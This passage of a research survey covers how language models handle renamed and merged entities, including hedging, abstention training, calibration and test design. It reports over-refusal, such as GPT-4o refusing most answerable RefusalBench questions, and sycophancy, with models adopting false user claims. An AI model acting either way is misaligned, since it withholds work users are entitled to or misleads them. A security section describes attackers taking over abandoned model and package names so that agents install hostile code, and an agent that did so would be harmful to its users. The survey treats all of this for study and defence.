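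No published test seems to measure how often language models use people's former names. RedirectQA, described earlier, tests whether a model can recall a fact about an entity when given another of its names, not whether the model uses an old name unprompted.

Research on misgendering, which means referring to someone by the wrong gender, shows why such a test would be hard to build. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to measure it. One checks which pronoun the model finds most probable in a fixed sentence. The other lets the model write freely and checks the first pronoun it uses. On six models and three datasets, the methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% for the less common pronoun "xe". People who read 2,400 of the generated texts also found problems that a pronoun check misses, such as needless gendered words and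 comments about the pronouns themselves.

A test for deadnaming would probably have similar gaps. A program that searches an answer for the former name would pass "Lindqvist published earlier work under a man's name", even though that sentence outs Lindqvist. It would also mark down an answer that included the former name because Lindqvist had asked for a full publication list.

### When an agent acts on an old name

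An outdated name in an answer may only confuse a reader. An agent, a system that carries out tasks, can do more damage if it uses an outdated name when installing software, sending files or paying bills, for example, because somebody else may now control that name. Package names, user accounts and web domains often become available again when their owners give them up.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates that an AI model's old name can come to refer to a different model. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, identifies each model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. If an author transfers a model to another account, the old address redirects to the new one. But if the author later deletes the old account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model at the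 old address, which then stops redirecting. A program that still uses the old address will download the stranger's model.

The researchers found such abandoned names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered to customers. They registered the names, uploaded models containing their own code, and deployed them through each service. The code ran and gave them access to the environment that hosted the model, even though the programs involved had worked exactly as configured. This was a controlled demonstration, and Google now scans for abandoned models.

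Criminals have used the same weakness. In May 2022 someone attacked ctx, a small Python package, by registering the expired domain of its developer's email address. The attacker used the address to reset the developer's password, then uploaded versions of ctx that collected users' environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. The package's name had not changed, so an agent that checked only for renames would have installed it.

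Neither case involved a language model choosing an outdated name, but a model with old training data could easily supply one. It might recommend the address that a project used in 2024, and an agent could run the command before anyone looked at it. Before it acts, the agent should therefore check for continuity, meaning evidence that whoever controls the name now is the original holder or a legitimate successor:

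- Compare the current account's creation date with the date of the source that recommended it. An account from last month can't be the one in a 2024 manual.
- Look for a notice of the change from the old holder, published before the name changed hands. The new holder's word is not enough.
- For software, compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. A match shows that the file is the same, though not that it is still safe to use.
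- For payments and private files, confirm the recipient through a contact that doesn't depend on the old name.

If these checks fail or the evidence is missing, the agent should stop and ask the user. Suppose Northgate let its web domain lapse after the merger, and a user asks an agent to email confidential test results to the institute. The address in the user's files may still accept mail. Before sending anything, the agent needs to find out who receives mail at that address, for instance by calling the number on Halden Orme's official registration.

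## When should a model hedge, and can it be trained to?

An agent that can't confirm who will receive a confidential file should stop and ask. Most questions about a renamed organisation carry less risk, and a model that stopped at every one wouldn't be very useful. It can choose among milder responses based on how likely the fact is to have changed and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Five responses to the same question

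In December 2026, a user asks the example model, "Who runs the Northgate Institute?" The model's data ends in June 2024. It covers Ruth Adeyemi's appointment and the change of name to Halden Centre, but not the merger. The table gives five possible responses, followed by a vague disclaimer for comparison.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| A plain answer | "Ruth Adeyemi." |
| An answer with its date | "In mid-2024 it was Ruth Adeyemi. The institute had just become the Halden Centre, so look under that name for anything newer." |
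| A search | The model looks up both names, then answers: "It is now part of Halden Orme, which Ruth Adeyemi runs." |
| A question to the user | "Do you need the current director, or the one in charge when a particular report came out?" |
| Abstaining | "I don't know who runs it now." |
| *A vague disclaimer* | "Ruth Adeyemi. Please note that my information may be out of date." |

A generic disclaimer that information may be out of date could be added to any answer, even one about the boiling point of water, so the user learns nothing from it about this particular answer. It doesn't give a date, identify the part that may have changed or suggest what to look up.

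Adding a date to an answer is a real hedge. "In mid-2024 it was Ruth Adeyemi" stays true even if Adeyemi resigned in 2025. The date should be that of the model's latest evidence, which may be months before its stated cutoff if the question is about a small laboratory. Models often can't recall when a fact was last confirmed, and then a rough date is the best they can give.

A quick search is better still, because the user gets the current fact instead of a warning. If the search finds nothing recent, the model can fall back on the dated answer.

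Asking the user a question helps only when the user has the missing information. Users know whether they are writing a letter or citing an old report, and which of the two programs called Grok Build they have installed. But someone who asks who runs the Northgate Institute probably hasn't heard of the merger, so asking them whether the institute still exists wouldn't help.

Abstaining makes sense when the model has no useful information, as with "Who runs Halden Orme?" Even then, the model should add that its information ends in mid-2024, so that the user doesn't take "I don't know of it" to mean "it doesn't exist". For the Northgate question, abstaining withholds a name that the user could check in a minute.

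### A simple rule for when to hedge

The following model is only an illustration, with invented rates and costs. Suppose that a certain kind of fact changes at a constant rate *r* per year. The chance that it still holds *t* years after the model's data ends is then

chance that it still holds = exp(−*rt*)

A rate is easier to picture as a half-life, the time after which half of such facts have changed. The rate *r* is 0.693 divided by the half-life, so if a director's post has a half-life of five years, *r* is about 0.139. For the name of a country, *r* might be 0.002, or one change per 500 country-years. The example model's data ended two and a half years before the question.

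Suppose that an undetected error does the user 10 units of harm and a hedge does 1, because the user has more to read and check. Without a hedge, the expected harm is 10 times the chance that the entity has changed. Hedging is therefore worthwhile when that chance is above 0.1.

| | A laboratory's director | A country's name |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fact still holds | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Chance that it has changed | 0.29 | 0.005 |
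| Expected cost of a plain answer | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a hedge | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Hedge | Plain answer |

With these numbers, the model should start to hedge about directors roughly nine months after its data ends, and about the names of countries after 53 years. Under the same rule, long lists need a hedge more than single facts do. If a user asks for the directors of ten laboratories, and the posts change independently, the chance that all ten names are still right is about 3%. One sentence at the top giving the date of the information would cover the whole list.

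Real posts don't change hands at a constant rate. A director with a fixed term is unlikely to leave in the first year and likely to leave at the end of the term. Specific news should also override the average rate. If the model's data had included a May 2024 announcement of the merger, the model should conclude that the centre's name had very probably changed by December 2026, even if laboratories rarely change their names. A good answer would mention the plan: "It was due to merge with Orme Laboratory in January 2025, and I don't know whether it did."

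One event can also change several facts at once. The merger ended the centre's name, its separate legal existence and possibly its web address on the same day, so treating these changes as independent would give the wrong odds.

The costs vary even more than the rates. If the user is about to make a large payment and an error costs 1,000 units, the threshold drops to 0.001, and even a country's name is worth checking. A hedge also helps only if the user acts on it. If half the users ignore it, it prevents only half the expected loss, and the threshold in the original example doubles to 0.2.

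Finally, the rule assumes that the model had the fact right to begin with and has a reasonable estimate of *r*. The models' own estimates are rough, as the RecencyQA results showed, but a developer could estimate rates from dated records, such as Wikidata's lists of past office-holders.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

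Earlier revisions were more specific. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, together with giving users what they need to make their own decisions. The February 2025 version named outdated information as one source of uncertainty and ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
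2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A dated answer is hard to place in this ranking. If Adeyemi had left in 2025, "In mid-2024 it was Ruth Adeyemi" would still be true, because it is only about 2024. Counting it as a hedged wrong answer would rank it below silence, even though it gives the user a true fact and a place to start looking.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Who runs the Northgate Institute?" has a false premise by December 2026, because the institute no longer exists. But the example model's data doesn't show this, so a rule about false premises can help only after the model searches.

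The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the October version, the model should cover the likely readings of an unclear request where it can and seek clarification as needed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. If so, the examples may not help much with a fact that has a 29% chance of being out of date.

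Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats unnecessary caveats and needlessly vague answers as faults.

The system prompts for Anthropic's chat app deal with outdated knowledge more directly. The one it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 stated the model's reliable cutoff and gave four instructions that bear on changed entities:

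- If someone asks about current matters, such as who holds an elected office, give the latest information available and mention that it may have changed.
- Tell the person that they can turn on web search for something newer.
- Without search, neither confirm nor deny claims about events after the cutoff.
- Don't bring up the cutoff unless it is relevant.

The third instruction is meant to prevent denial. The last one should prevent the vague disclaimer, though the model still has to judge what is relevant. The rate model is an attempt to capture that judgement.

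None of this guarantees the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Commercial pressure can also work against hedging. In March 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give better answers when searching the web and to cut unnecessary caveats. A model can do both by dropping the disclaimers and keeping the dates, but training that penalizes caveats in general could remove the dates too. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on how models express confidence, found that the people who rate answers for training tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

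### Do models decline more questions about recent events?

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events from 2015 to April 2025. The events came from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and the world as a whole. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from the sources Wikipedia cited and also marked the answers. It agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

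Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 but clearly lower for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused far more questions about the later period, which includes events after their cutoffs. Missing knowledge seems to be the main reason accuracy fell. GPT-4.1, which has a later cutoff than GPT-4o, beat it by 14 percentage points on the full set but by only 2 on events before 2023.

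A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, because some refusals had other causes. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, often declined questions about events well before its cutoff, which lowered its overall score. Qwen2 72B declined more often when asked about the same event in a language other than English.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test differs from the Northgate question. A model that hasn't learned about an election has no earlier result for it to give by mistake, and the gap may be fairly easy to notice. When a fact has changed, the model still has the old answer, which looks complete. Stale answers were common in evolveQA, and in ViAdminShift with newer models, even for changes old enough to be in the training data. So a model that properly declines questions about new events may still give a former director's name without hedging.

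### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, argues that ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess can only help. The paper proposes penalising wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is.

Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

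*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, so the model does better to abstain below that level. In general, a penalty of *c* sets the threshold at *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). *TruthRL*, another 2025 paper, trained models with a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5.

Developers can use such scores in *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works only to the extent that the model has some internal sign of how likely it is to be right. If the program marks answers against facts from June 2024, the model also learns how reliable its answers were then, whereas a user in December 2026 needs to know how reliable they still are.

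When an entity may have changed, a model should have a third option besides answering and abstaining, which is to say what was true as of a given date. Let *a* be the chance that the model had the fact right when its data ended, and *s* the chance that the fact still holds. For Northgate's director, suppose *a* is 0.9 and *s*, taken from the rate model, is 0.71. An answer without a date is then right with a probability of about 0.64. This is below the 0.75 threshold for answering, so the model learns to abstain under this reward, even though an answer with a date would be right with a probability of 0.9.

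A possible remedy is to add a reward of 0.6 for an answer that states the date it applies to and was correct on that date, with the usual −3 if it was not.

| Expected reward | Plain answer | Dated answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's director (*s* = 0.71) | −0.44 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A country's name (*s* = 0.995) | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0 |

The model now does best by giving a date with the director's name and stating the country's name without one. With these values, a dated answer is better than a plain one whenever the chance of a change is above 0.1, because the model gives up 0.4 to avoid a possible loss of 4. This is the same threshold as in the cost example. A dated answer is better than abstaining when *a* is above about 0.83. This extension is a calculation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on changed entities.

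### Training models to abstain on questions about time

The closest experiment, in *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests only abstention. It uses TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about some 5,500 changing facts. Each question comes with a long passage, and the model has to answer from it or write "No Answer". The easy questions mostly give an explicit date, while the hard ones use looser expressions such as "early 1980s". When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom TimeQA lists as her husband only from 1968.

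The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the right answers, with a longer procedure:

1. OpenAI's o1 model wrote out its reasoning for a sample of questions. The researchers kept the cases in which it reached the right answer, 2,119 easy and 1,045 hard.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on this reasoning.
3. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each question.

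The model earned 1 point for correctly responding "No Answer" to an unanswerable question. For an answerable question, it could earn up to 2 points, one for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words. It earned nothing for answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one. It earned another half point for correct formatting.

| Exact matches, with the passage supplied | Easy | Hard |
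|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B before training | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| After reasoning examples and reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | 44.1% | 37.1% |

Passing GPT-4o is impressive for a model this small, although the lead depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o received only the sentences relevant to the date, it scored 45.2% on the easy questions and 34.1% on the hard ones. Phrasing partly explains the low scores after ordinary fine-tuning, since overlap with the right answers rose even as exact matches fell. Reinforcement learning failed without the reasoning examples.

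The results for abstention are less encouraging. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced needless abstentions, but the model also answered more questions that had no answer. Reinforcement learning helped on the easy questions, where the paper reports a 20% higher rate of correct abstention than with fine-tuning alone. On the hard questions, it led the model to answer many more of the unanswerable ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that abstaining correctly on complicated questions is harder than giving a speculative answer. The reward probably contributed too, because it can favor guessing. Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that a question has no answer and a 25% chance that its best guess is right. Abstaining earns 0.4 points on average, while guessing earns at least 0.5. With the 3-point penalty described above, the same guess would lose 2 points on average.

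The share of unanswerable questions also mattered. At 12.4%, the share in the original easy set, the model largely ignored the option to abstain, but when the researchers raised it to 50%, the model abstained on everything. Even without training, showing the model negative examples in the prompt made it abstain more, both when it should and when it shouldn't.

The researchers tested the trained models on questions unrelated to time to see whether the skill carried over. One of the test sets, SQuAD v2, contained 1,531 unanswerable questions.

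| Model and training on the easy TimeQA questions | Correct abstentions, out of 1,531 | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, none | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on these questions. Fine-tuning made the 7B model abstain correctly far more often, but it also added 311 needless abstentions. The smaller model's correct abstentions fell on SQuAD v2, although the paper describes the gains from fine-tuning on easy questions as consistent across both model sizes.

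The study covers English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models may transfer the skill better. For renamed entities, the training also doesn't teach a model to judge from the time elapsed and the kind of fact. The example model would have to do this because it has no passage about the merger, whereas in TimeQA the passage contains the evidence that a question has no answer.

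### Training the wording of a hedge

Other methods train a model to give a confidence level with its answers. They aim for *calibration*, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 70 should be correct.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues asked models to give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and *q*. With *q* at 1, a right answer therefore earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. The expected reward is then *p*², so the training still favors the answer most likely to be right. On a set of multi-step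 reasoning questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this method, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same.

A confidence score after an answer falls short of a hedge because it doesn't tell the user what might be wrong. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to state its confidence within the text, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". During training, another model used each text to answer related questions, and the reward depended on how accurate and well calibrated those answers were.

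This approach seems well suited to changed entities, because it rewards hedges according to how useful they are to the reader. If every text ended with the same disclaimer, the reader could not tell that a director's name is more likely to be out of date than a founding date, and would doubt the date too much or trust the name too much. A dated statement such as "Adeyemi was director in mid-2024" would let the reader be confident about 2024 and less confident about 2026.

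Neither paper tests facts that change after the training data ends. To teach a model to doubt such facts, a developer could take one with training data up to June 2024, put a date in December 2026 in the prompt, and grade its answers against the facts as of December 2026. The model would lose points for confident answers that were out of date, and might learn how often different kinds of facts change. The developer would need to use different entities in the final test, because the model might have learned the new facts about the entities it was trained on.

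### A proposal: changed entities and unchanged controls

For changes after the data snapshot, it would be a mistake to pair entities that changed with similar ones that did not and train the model to hedge only about the first group. The invented Wexley Laboratory, for example, still has the director it had in June 2024. Nothing in the model's data shows that Northgate changed and Wexley did not, so the model could learn to hedge about one and answer plainly about the other only by memorising which was which.

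Under this proposal, both should get a dated answer. The controls that call for a plain answer should be facts that rarely or never change, or facts for which the model has current evidence.

| Question in December 2026 | What the model has | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs the Northgate Institute? | Data to June 2024 | Dated answer |
| Who directs the Wexley Laboratory? | Data to June 2024 | Dated answer |
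| When did the Northgate Institute open? | Data to June 2024 | "2015" |
| Who directed the Northgate Institute in 2019? | Data to June 2024 | "Paul Venn" |
| Who runs Halden Orme? | A page from this month | "Ruth Adeyemi" |
| Who runs Halden Orme? | No page, and no search tool | Abstain, and give the date the data ends |

If a search tool is available, the target for the first two rows should be a search. The set should also include true and false reports of changes from users, so that the model doesn't learn to accept or deny every report. The proportions need testing because the results on TimeQA show that too many unanswerable questions can make a model abstain on everything.

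Such examples might teach only a verbal habit. The model might learn to put "In mid-2024" before any sentence about a director, regardless of how likely the fact is to have changed. This is a serious worry because the TimeQA training did not carry over to other questions. Both calibration papers, however, report improvements on kinds of questions that were not used in training, but their methods reward accurate confidence and don't ask the model to copy a set phrase. That is a good reason to use the paired examples for a first round of fine-tuning and a reward for accurate confidence in the rest of the training.

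A model that hedges out of habit would also respond differently to changed circumstances than one that weighs the chance of a change. If the prompt gives a date one week after the data ends, the model that weighs the chance should mostly drop its hedge about a director, while the habitual one would keep it. The two would also differ if the prompt included a current page, or if the question concerned a kind of post that never appeared in training, such as the captain of a ship.

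Even a habit of hedging could be of some use if the model applied it to the right kinds of fact. Under the rate model, whether to hedge depends mostly on the type of fact and the time elapsed, so "date every answer about who holds a post" is a decent rule for a model whose data is two years old. The habit does harm when the model extends it to founding dates and capital cities, because users who see a date on every answer will stop reading the dates.

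## How should a model's handling of changed entities be tested?

A useful test should include both changed and unchanged entities, so that a model can't do well simply by always hedging or never hedging. It should also include questions about former names and dates of change, which most benchmarks leave out. The following design is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately. No published study seems to have combined them all.

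### Choosing entities and events

Registries and knowledge bases can supply change events with dates and sources. Researchers should label each event by kind, because a total score mostly reflects whichever kind is most common. ViAdminShift, for example, has almost no plain renames, so its overall results are a poor measure of how models handle them.

Each event also falls before, near or after the tested model's training cutoff. The Northgate rename of March 2024 is near the example model's cutoff of June 2024, but well before the cutoff of a model trained in 2026. "Near" could mean the twelve months before the cutoff, when coverage is usually thin.

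Since stated cutoffs can be months off, researchers should measure where each model's knowledge ends. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. The model picks each answer from three or four options. They place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. For Llama 3.3 70B this was mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Exact monthly figures are probably harder to learn than a company's name, so a test of renames should repeat the procedure with facts closer to its subject, such as who held a post in each quarter.

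Asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts, but within the period its knowledge covered, it correctly answered 75% of the questions it said it didn't know the answer to.

To guard against lucky guesses, Qian and colleagues also excluded from the accuracy score the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Tests of names need a similar precaution, because most organisations keep the same name from one year to the next, and a model that always gives the oldest name it knows will be right about all of these. Scores for changed and unchanged entities should therefore be kept separate.

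Researchers should match each changed entity with an unchanged one of similar type, size and country, so that the model can't use those features to guess which entities changed. A third group of test items should contain invented renames of unchanged entities. For instance, a user might say that the Wexley Laboratory is now the Tarn Institute, when it has kept its name. Researchers should keep these items private and write new ones for each round of testing, because a later model could learn the false renames if published items ended up in its training data.

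### Old and new names, earlier and later dates

A rename leads to at least four questions about each fact, because both the name and the date can come from before or after the change. For the director of the example institute, good answers would be:

| Name in the question | In 2019 | In April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate Institute | Paul Venn | Ruth Adeyemi (it was the Halden Centre by then) |
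| Halden Centre | Paul Venn (it was the Northgate Institute then) | Ruth Adeyemi |

A model that is right only in the top row has probably not connected the new name to the old one. If it is right only in the 2019 column, it has connected the names but its facts are out of date. RedirectQA's questions that use former names could be added to this set if someone separated them from the questions that use other aliases.

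If a question asks who directed a merged organisation such as Halden Orme in 2019, before the merger, it has no direct answer, but the model could name the directors of the two predecessors.

### With and without search

A test with search enabled is closer to what users get, but its result also depends on whether the model searches. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a case from January 2026. Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." Two days after the attack, researchers at Columbia University asked the same question, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

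CJR concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. That seems likely, since OpenAI probably did not retrain the model in two days, but far more news was online by the second test. A controlled test would run every question with search off, with search available, and with a relevant page already in the prompt. If a model does well with the page but badly with search available, the problem lies in its decision to search or in the search results. The test should also run each question several times, because a model may search on one attempt and not on the next.

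Researchers should also fix the date in the system prompt and record it. The software for many open models inserts the current date automatically, so the same test can send a different prompt each day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect on six models and four benchmarks whose correct answers don't depend on the date. Changing one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of items between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. None of the eleven evaluation packages they checked fixes the date by default. The problem is worse for changed entities because the date also determines which answers are right.

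### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Same-entity accuracy | Share of pairs of names for which the model correctly judges whether both belong to one entity |
| Agreement across names | Share of facts for which the model gives the same answer under every name |
| Error in the date of change | Median gap between the model's date and the true one, in months |
| Denial rate | Share of true reports of a change that the model rejects |
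| Recall of hedging | Of the answers that need a hedge, the share that have one |
| Precision of hedging | Of the answers with a hedge, the share that need one |
| Needless hedging | Of the answers that need no hedge, the share that have one |

Same-entity accuracy should be the average of accuracy on "yes" pairs, such as Northgate Institute and Halden Centre, and accuracy on "no" pairs, such as Halden Centre and Halden Orme. A model that answers "yes" for every pair then scores 50%.

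Agreement between a model's answers under an entity's different names is meaningful only alongside accuracy. A test that reports the error in the model's dates of change should also report the share of changes for which the model gives no date. Otherwise a model could improve its score by giving dates only when its confidence is high.

*TIAR* (2026) adapts its precision and recall measures for hedging from AbstentionBench, an abstention benchmark that combines 20 datasets and includes stale information among six reasons to abstain. In tests of changed entities, a vague disclaimer should not count as a hedge.

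### An example with 200 items

Suppose a test has 100 questions about entities that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff and 100 about unchanged facts, such as founding dates. The model hedges on 80 of the first group and 30 of the second.

- Recall is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80.
- Precision is 80 ÷ (80 + 30) = 0.73.
- Needless hedging is 30 ÷ 100 = 30%.

On a test with 100 changed and 100 unchanged facts, a model that hedged on everything would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.50, but its needless hedging would be 100%. Precision also depends on the mix of questions. A model that hedged on 80 of the changed facts and 30 of the unchanged ones would have a precision of 80 ÷ 110 = 0.73. If the test had 900 unchanged facts and the model still hedged on 30% of them, its precision would fall to 80 ÷ 350 = 0.23. Recall and needless hedging would not change, so they are better for comparing results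 from different tests.

The second group must consist of facts that need no hedge. As the Wexley example showed, a current director's name needs one even if it hasn't changed. Suppose 20 of the 100 "unchanged" questions concerned current directors, and the model hedged on all 20. Moving these questions to the first group, where they belong, makes the model look much better, although its answers are the same. Recall becomes 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83, precision 100 ÷ 110 = 0.91 and needless hedging 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%.

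A hedge is also reasonable if the model is unsure of a fact for some other reason, such as never having learned a laboratory's founding date. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) deals with this by counting an abstention as unnecessary only if the model has answered the same question correctly under good conditions. The same rule would work for hedges.

Two hundred items are enough for a rough overall result. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the recall of 80% and 9 points for the needless hedging of 30%. But eight kinds of event and three positions relative to the cutoff make 24 combinations, so each would have only about four changed items. To compare renames with mergers, or events near the cutoff with later ones, researchers would need at least 50 changed items per combination, or 1,200 in total.

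### Accepting true reports without accepting false ones

A model can get a denial rate of zero by believing everything users tell it. Researchers call such excessive agreement *sycophancy*. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that it is closely related to useful updating. They gave models factual questions with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, and attributed the claim either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. The claim was correct in half of the cases.

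| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted the reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test with only false claims from users would favour Opus 5. But Opus 5 also rejected most claims from reliable sources, many of which were right. Prompts that warned models against agreeing with users also made them less likely to accept claims from reliable sources. These were exam-style questions with fixed answers, so the rates for recent renames could be quite different. The trade-off still seems likely to apply, and a developer who reduces sycophancy may unknowingly make the model reject more true claims.

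The test should therefore pair true reports with invented ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does something similar, using correct user beliefs as a reference condition. For the example model, the target responses would be:

| What the model has | True report: "The Halden Centre is now part of Halden Orme" | Invented report: "The Wexley Laboratory is now the Tarn Institute" |
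|---|---|---|
| Data to June 2024 | Neither confirm nor deny | Neither confirm nor deny |
| A current page from the organisation | Accept | Reject, and cite the page |

When given a current page, a good model accepts nearly all the true reports and almost none of the invented ones. The difference between these two acceptance rates is a useful summary because it is zero both for a model that accepts every report and for one that rejects every report.

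A question can also contain a false claim. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from a supplied text and introduced flaws of 176 kinds at three levels of severity. In one of the mildest, the question asks for the chief executive of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary". InnoTech doesn't belong to Google, but the text names John Doe as its chief executive, and the model is expected to give his name. More serious flaws call for a refusal, as when a question asks how many Model Z cars a company sold but, according to the text, the car never went on sale.

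Tests of changed entities can sensibly distinguish false claims that affect the answer from those that don't. A wrong claim about who owns a company does not prevent the model from naming its chief executive, but it does affect a question about when the owner bought it. The InnoTech item can't test whether the model accepted the false claim, because "John Doe" is correct either way. An adapted version would have two forms, one with the true parent company and one with a false one, and would include a page that names the real parent. The grader would mark the chief executive and the treatment of the ownership claim separately. If Google is the false parent, "John Doe runs Google's subsidiary InnoTech" would pass on the first and fail on the second.

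RefusalBench's results also show why both missed refusals and unnecessary refusals matter. On questions with a single document, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%, counting a refusal as correct only if it gave the right reason. With several documents, the best model reached 47.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

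Grading responses only as "accepts" or "denies" would lose information. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often respond to false statements ambiguously, mixing agreement with indirect correction, in all five languages it tested. A workable scale would have at least four labels: accepts, can't confirm, disputes part of the report, and denies.

The "disputes part" label would help with cases like one that a user posted on a Microsoft forum in May 2026. Coleman (2026), in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, complained that Microsoft's chatbot rejected news of the capture even after seeing links to it, and that it denied that the Department of Defense is now called the Department of War. If this one person's account of a single conversation is accurate, the first response is plainly a denial, but the second is partly right because the department's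 legal name had not changed.

### How answer keys go out of date

An answer key records facts as of a certain date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, then looked for the current answers on Wikipedia and, if necessary, elsewhere on the web. They compared the current answers with the benchmarks' keys and with the answers of eight language models, as of 19 July 2025. The percentages below are shares of the questions whose answers can change, not of the whole benchmarks.

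| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answers in the key | Up-to-date model answers that the key marks wrong, lowest and highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

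SelfAware's key, for example, still gives China as the world's most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India.

Jiang and colleagues link the outdated answers in the keys to the benchmarks' release dates, but age explains only part of the problem. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart, yet BoolQ has more than twice the share of outdated answers. The figures also contain some error, since 89.5% of the 105 retrieved answers that annotators checked against the evidence were accurate. The highest figure in the last column, 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini, almost equals the share of outdated answers in the Natural Questions key. GPT-4o-mini would have had to give the current answer to nearly every question whose key was outdated. That is hard to believe of a small model released a year before the check, so some of these cases are probably errors in matching answers.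 Even if the true rates are well below those in the table, they are large enough to change the ranking of two similar models.

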